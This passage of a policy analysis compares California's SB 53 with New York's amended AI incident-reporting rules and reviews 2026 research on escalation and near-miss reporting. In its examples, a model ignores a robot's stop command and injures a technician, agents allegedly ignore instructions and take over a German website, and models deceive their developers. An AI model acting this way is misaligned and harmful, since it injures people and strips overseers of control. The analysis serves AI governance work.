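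However, the amended act drops the passed bill's test of whether the attack was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, so the developer loses one argument for not reporting the attack.

If the attacker is still at large with more of the chemical, SB 53 and the amended act also require the developer to give a warning within 24 hours. The passed bill had no such rule, so a developer could have waited the full 72 hours.

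### One injury at a smaller developer

A technician presses the stop button on a laboratory robot that runs on a frontier model. The model ignores the command, and the robot's arm breaks the technician's hand. The model's developer has $200 million in yearly revenue.

Both SB 53 and the amended act require a report, because someone lost control of a frontier model and a person was hurt. Neither law lets the attorney general fine this developer for not reporting, since its revenue is below $500 million.

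Under the passed bill, whether a company had to report at all depended on its spending on computing, not its revenue. Suppose a company rented chips at $3 an hour, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $83 million. The model would cross the amended act's threshold but not meet the passed bill's additional requirement of more than $100 million in computing costs. As computing got cheaper, more developers would have fallen outside the passed bill.

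If the company had spent enough to count as a large developer, it would still have had to decide whether one broken hand was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It might not have been if the model ran only one robot. If the model also ran the valves at several chemical plants, its failure to stop on command would be much more worrying. A company that wrongly decided not to report the incident could have owed a penalty of up to $10 million.

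### Where the duty narrowed and where it widened

The 2026 amendments removed most of the duty to report events in which nobody is hurt. Developers no longer have to report the theft, and they probably don't have to report the escaped agents either. They must still report deception, but only if it materially increases risk, and they no longer have to report deception that a test was designed to produce.

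In other cases, the amendments expanded the duty to report. A developer that loses control of a model must now report it if even one person is injured, even if there is no wider danger. The threshold for a catastrophe is also lower. Developers with low revenue or low computing costs are not exempt, although smaller developers face no fine for failing to report.

The amendments dropped thefts and escapes and lowered the casualty threshold. This was a poor exchange for a law meant to inform the state, because it narrowed the reporting duty for events the state is least likely to discover on its own and widened it for events the state would mostly hear about anyway. Police and hospitals will know about a chemical attack within the hour, even if they do not know that a model helped, but a developer may be the only party that knows its weights have been stolen. Deception is the important exception,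 since a developer is also likely to be alone in discovering it.

### What the 2026 research tested

Two research papers from 2026 examine the kind of definition that New York borrowed. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. They asked at which step each incident would have triggered a response and on what evidence, then changed details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents called for an international response, two for an alert and three for no action.

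This tested the researchers' own criteria, not SB 53. Reading SB 53 alongside the results, they argue that it mostly requires reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see the dangerous event but not the resulting harm. They would treat three kinds of event as urgent regardless of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control over a model.

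The paper uses the wrong definition for stolen weights. It describes SB 53 as requiring "death, bodily injury, or property damage" and cites section 1107. That section of the California Labor Code does include property damage, but it belongs to the whistleblower chapter and helps determine which employees the law protects. The definition that governs companies' reports is in section 22757.11 of a different code and covers only death or bodily injury. The mistake makes SB 53's reporting duty look broader than it is, so the correct text strengthens the paper's main criticism.

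In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote the correct definition, changing only the spelling. They compare definitions but don't apply them to cases. They note that SB 53 includes deceptive evasion even if it causes no harm, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened.

They give an incomplete account of New York's earlier version, writing that it tied safety incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The passed bill used those figures to define critical harm, but most of its reportable incidents required only evidence that such harm had become more likely. A reader could wrongly conclude that the earlier version required reports only after disasters, when it covered more events that caused no harm than the version that replaced it did.

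### The case for reporting before harm

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. LawAI criticized SB 53's catastrophe threshold as "an exceptionally high bar for what is a basic, low-cost reporting requirement", and said governments would presumably want the information before a mass disaster.

Other fields often require it. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, and international banking rules treat near misses as useful data on a bank's risks. DFS regulates banks, so it should be familiar with the banking approach. AI is behind these fields. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI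 Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Gomez and colleagues set three conditions for acting before harm occurs: little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm without action, and no single party able to see both the danger and the resulting injury. The theft of a model that can help design weapons could meet all three. The developer sees the theft, but the police might be the ones who later see the attack. A warning would be most useful in the days between the two.

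The agent incidents suggest how an earlier report might have helped. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). If OpenAI had known at the time, and a law had required it to report within 72 hours, officials could have had about two months before the Hugging Face hack to ask about the company's test environments, though they might not have asked the right questions.

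After the hack, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all" and asked leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Wiener and Bores had each sponsored a law on reporting AI incidents, but neither law as it now stands would clearly require a company to report this one.

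### Vagueness and too many reports

The argument for waiting until someone is injured is that an injury is a fact, so a developer knows what it has to report and the attorney general can prove that it failed to. Near misses require a judgment about harm that did not happen. Even the criteria that Gomez and colleagues designed excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

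A broad reporting duty could also make serious incidents harder to spot. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring already produces large numbers of alerts that people have to check. They also ask whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. If a thousand copies of an agent each try a forbidden action, the developer might have to send the state one report or a thousand.

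The number of reports may be manageable if the law counts only fairly serious events. California's complaint attributes more than 80 losses of control during testing to OpenAI. If five developers each filed 80 such reports in a year, and an official spent half a day on each, the 400 reports would take 200 working days, or roughly one person's year. That is a lot for an office with one announced full-time hire, but the office could recruit a second. The passed bill's category of "behavior other than at the request of a user" could have produced far more reports if companies had applied the evidence test cautiously.

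Companies would also have to pay for the monitoring that finds near misses. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. This concern applies more to OpenAI's proposal that California require monitoring than to a duty to report what a company already knows.

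European officials can also learn about near misses by asking companies for information. The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, although legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. DIGIT has no express power to demand such information, so New York depends more on its definition of a reportable incident.

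The objections about vagueness and volume apply more to some events than to others. Theft of a frontier model's weights is easier to recognize than a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and is probably rare, so a duty to report every confirmed theft would add little uncertainty and few reports. It is also fairly clear when a model has entered another organization's systems without permission, though the agent incidents suggest this is more common than theft. The objections are strongest against a general duty to report whatever a model does without being asked, which was the broadest item on the passed bill's list.
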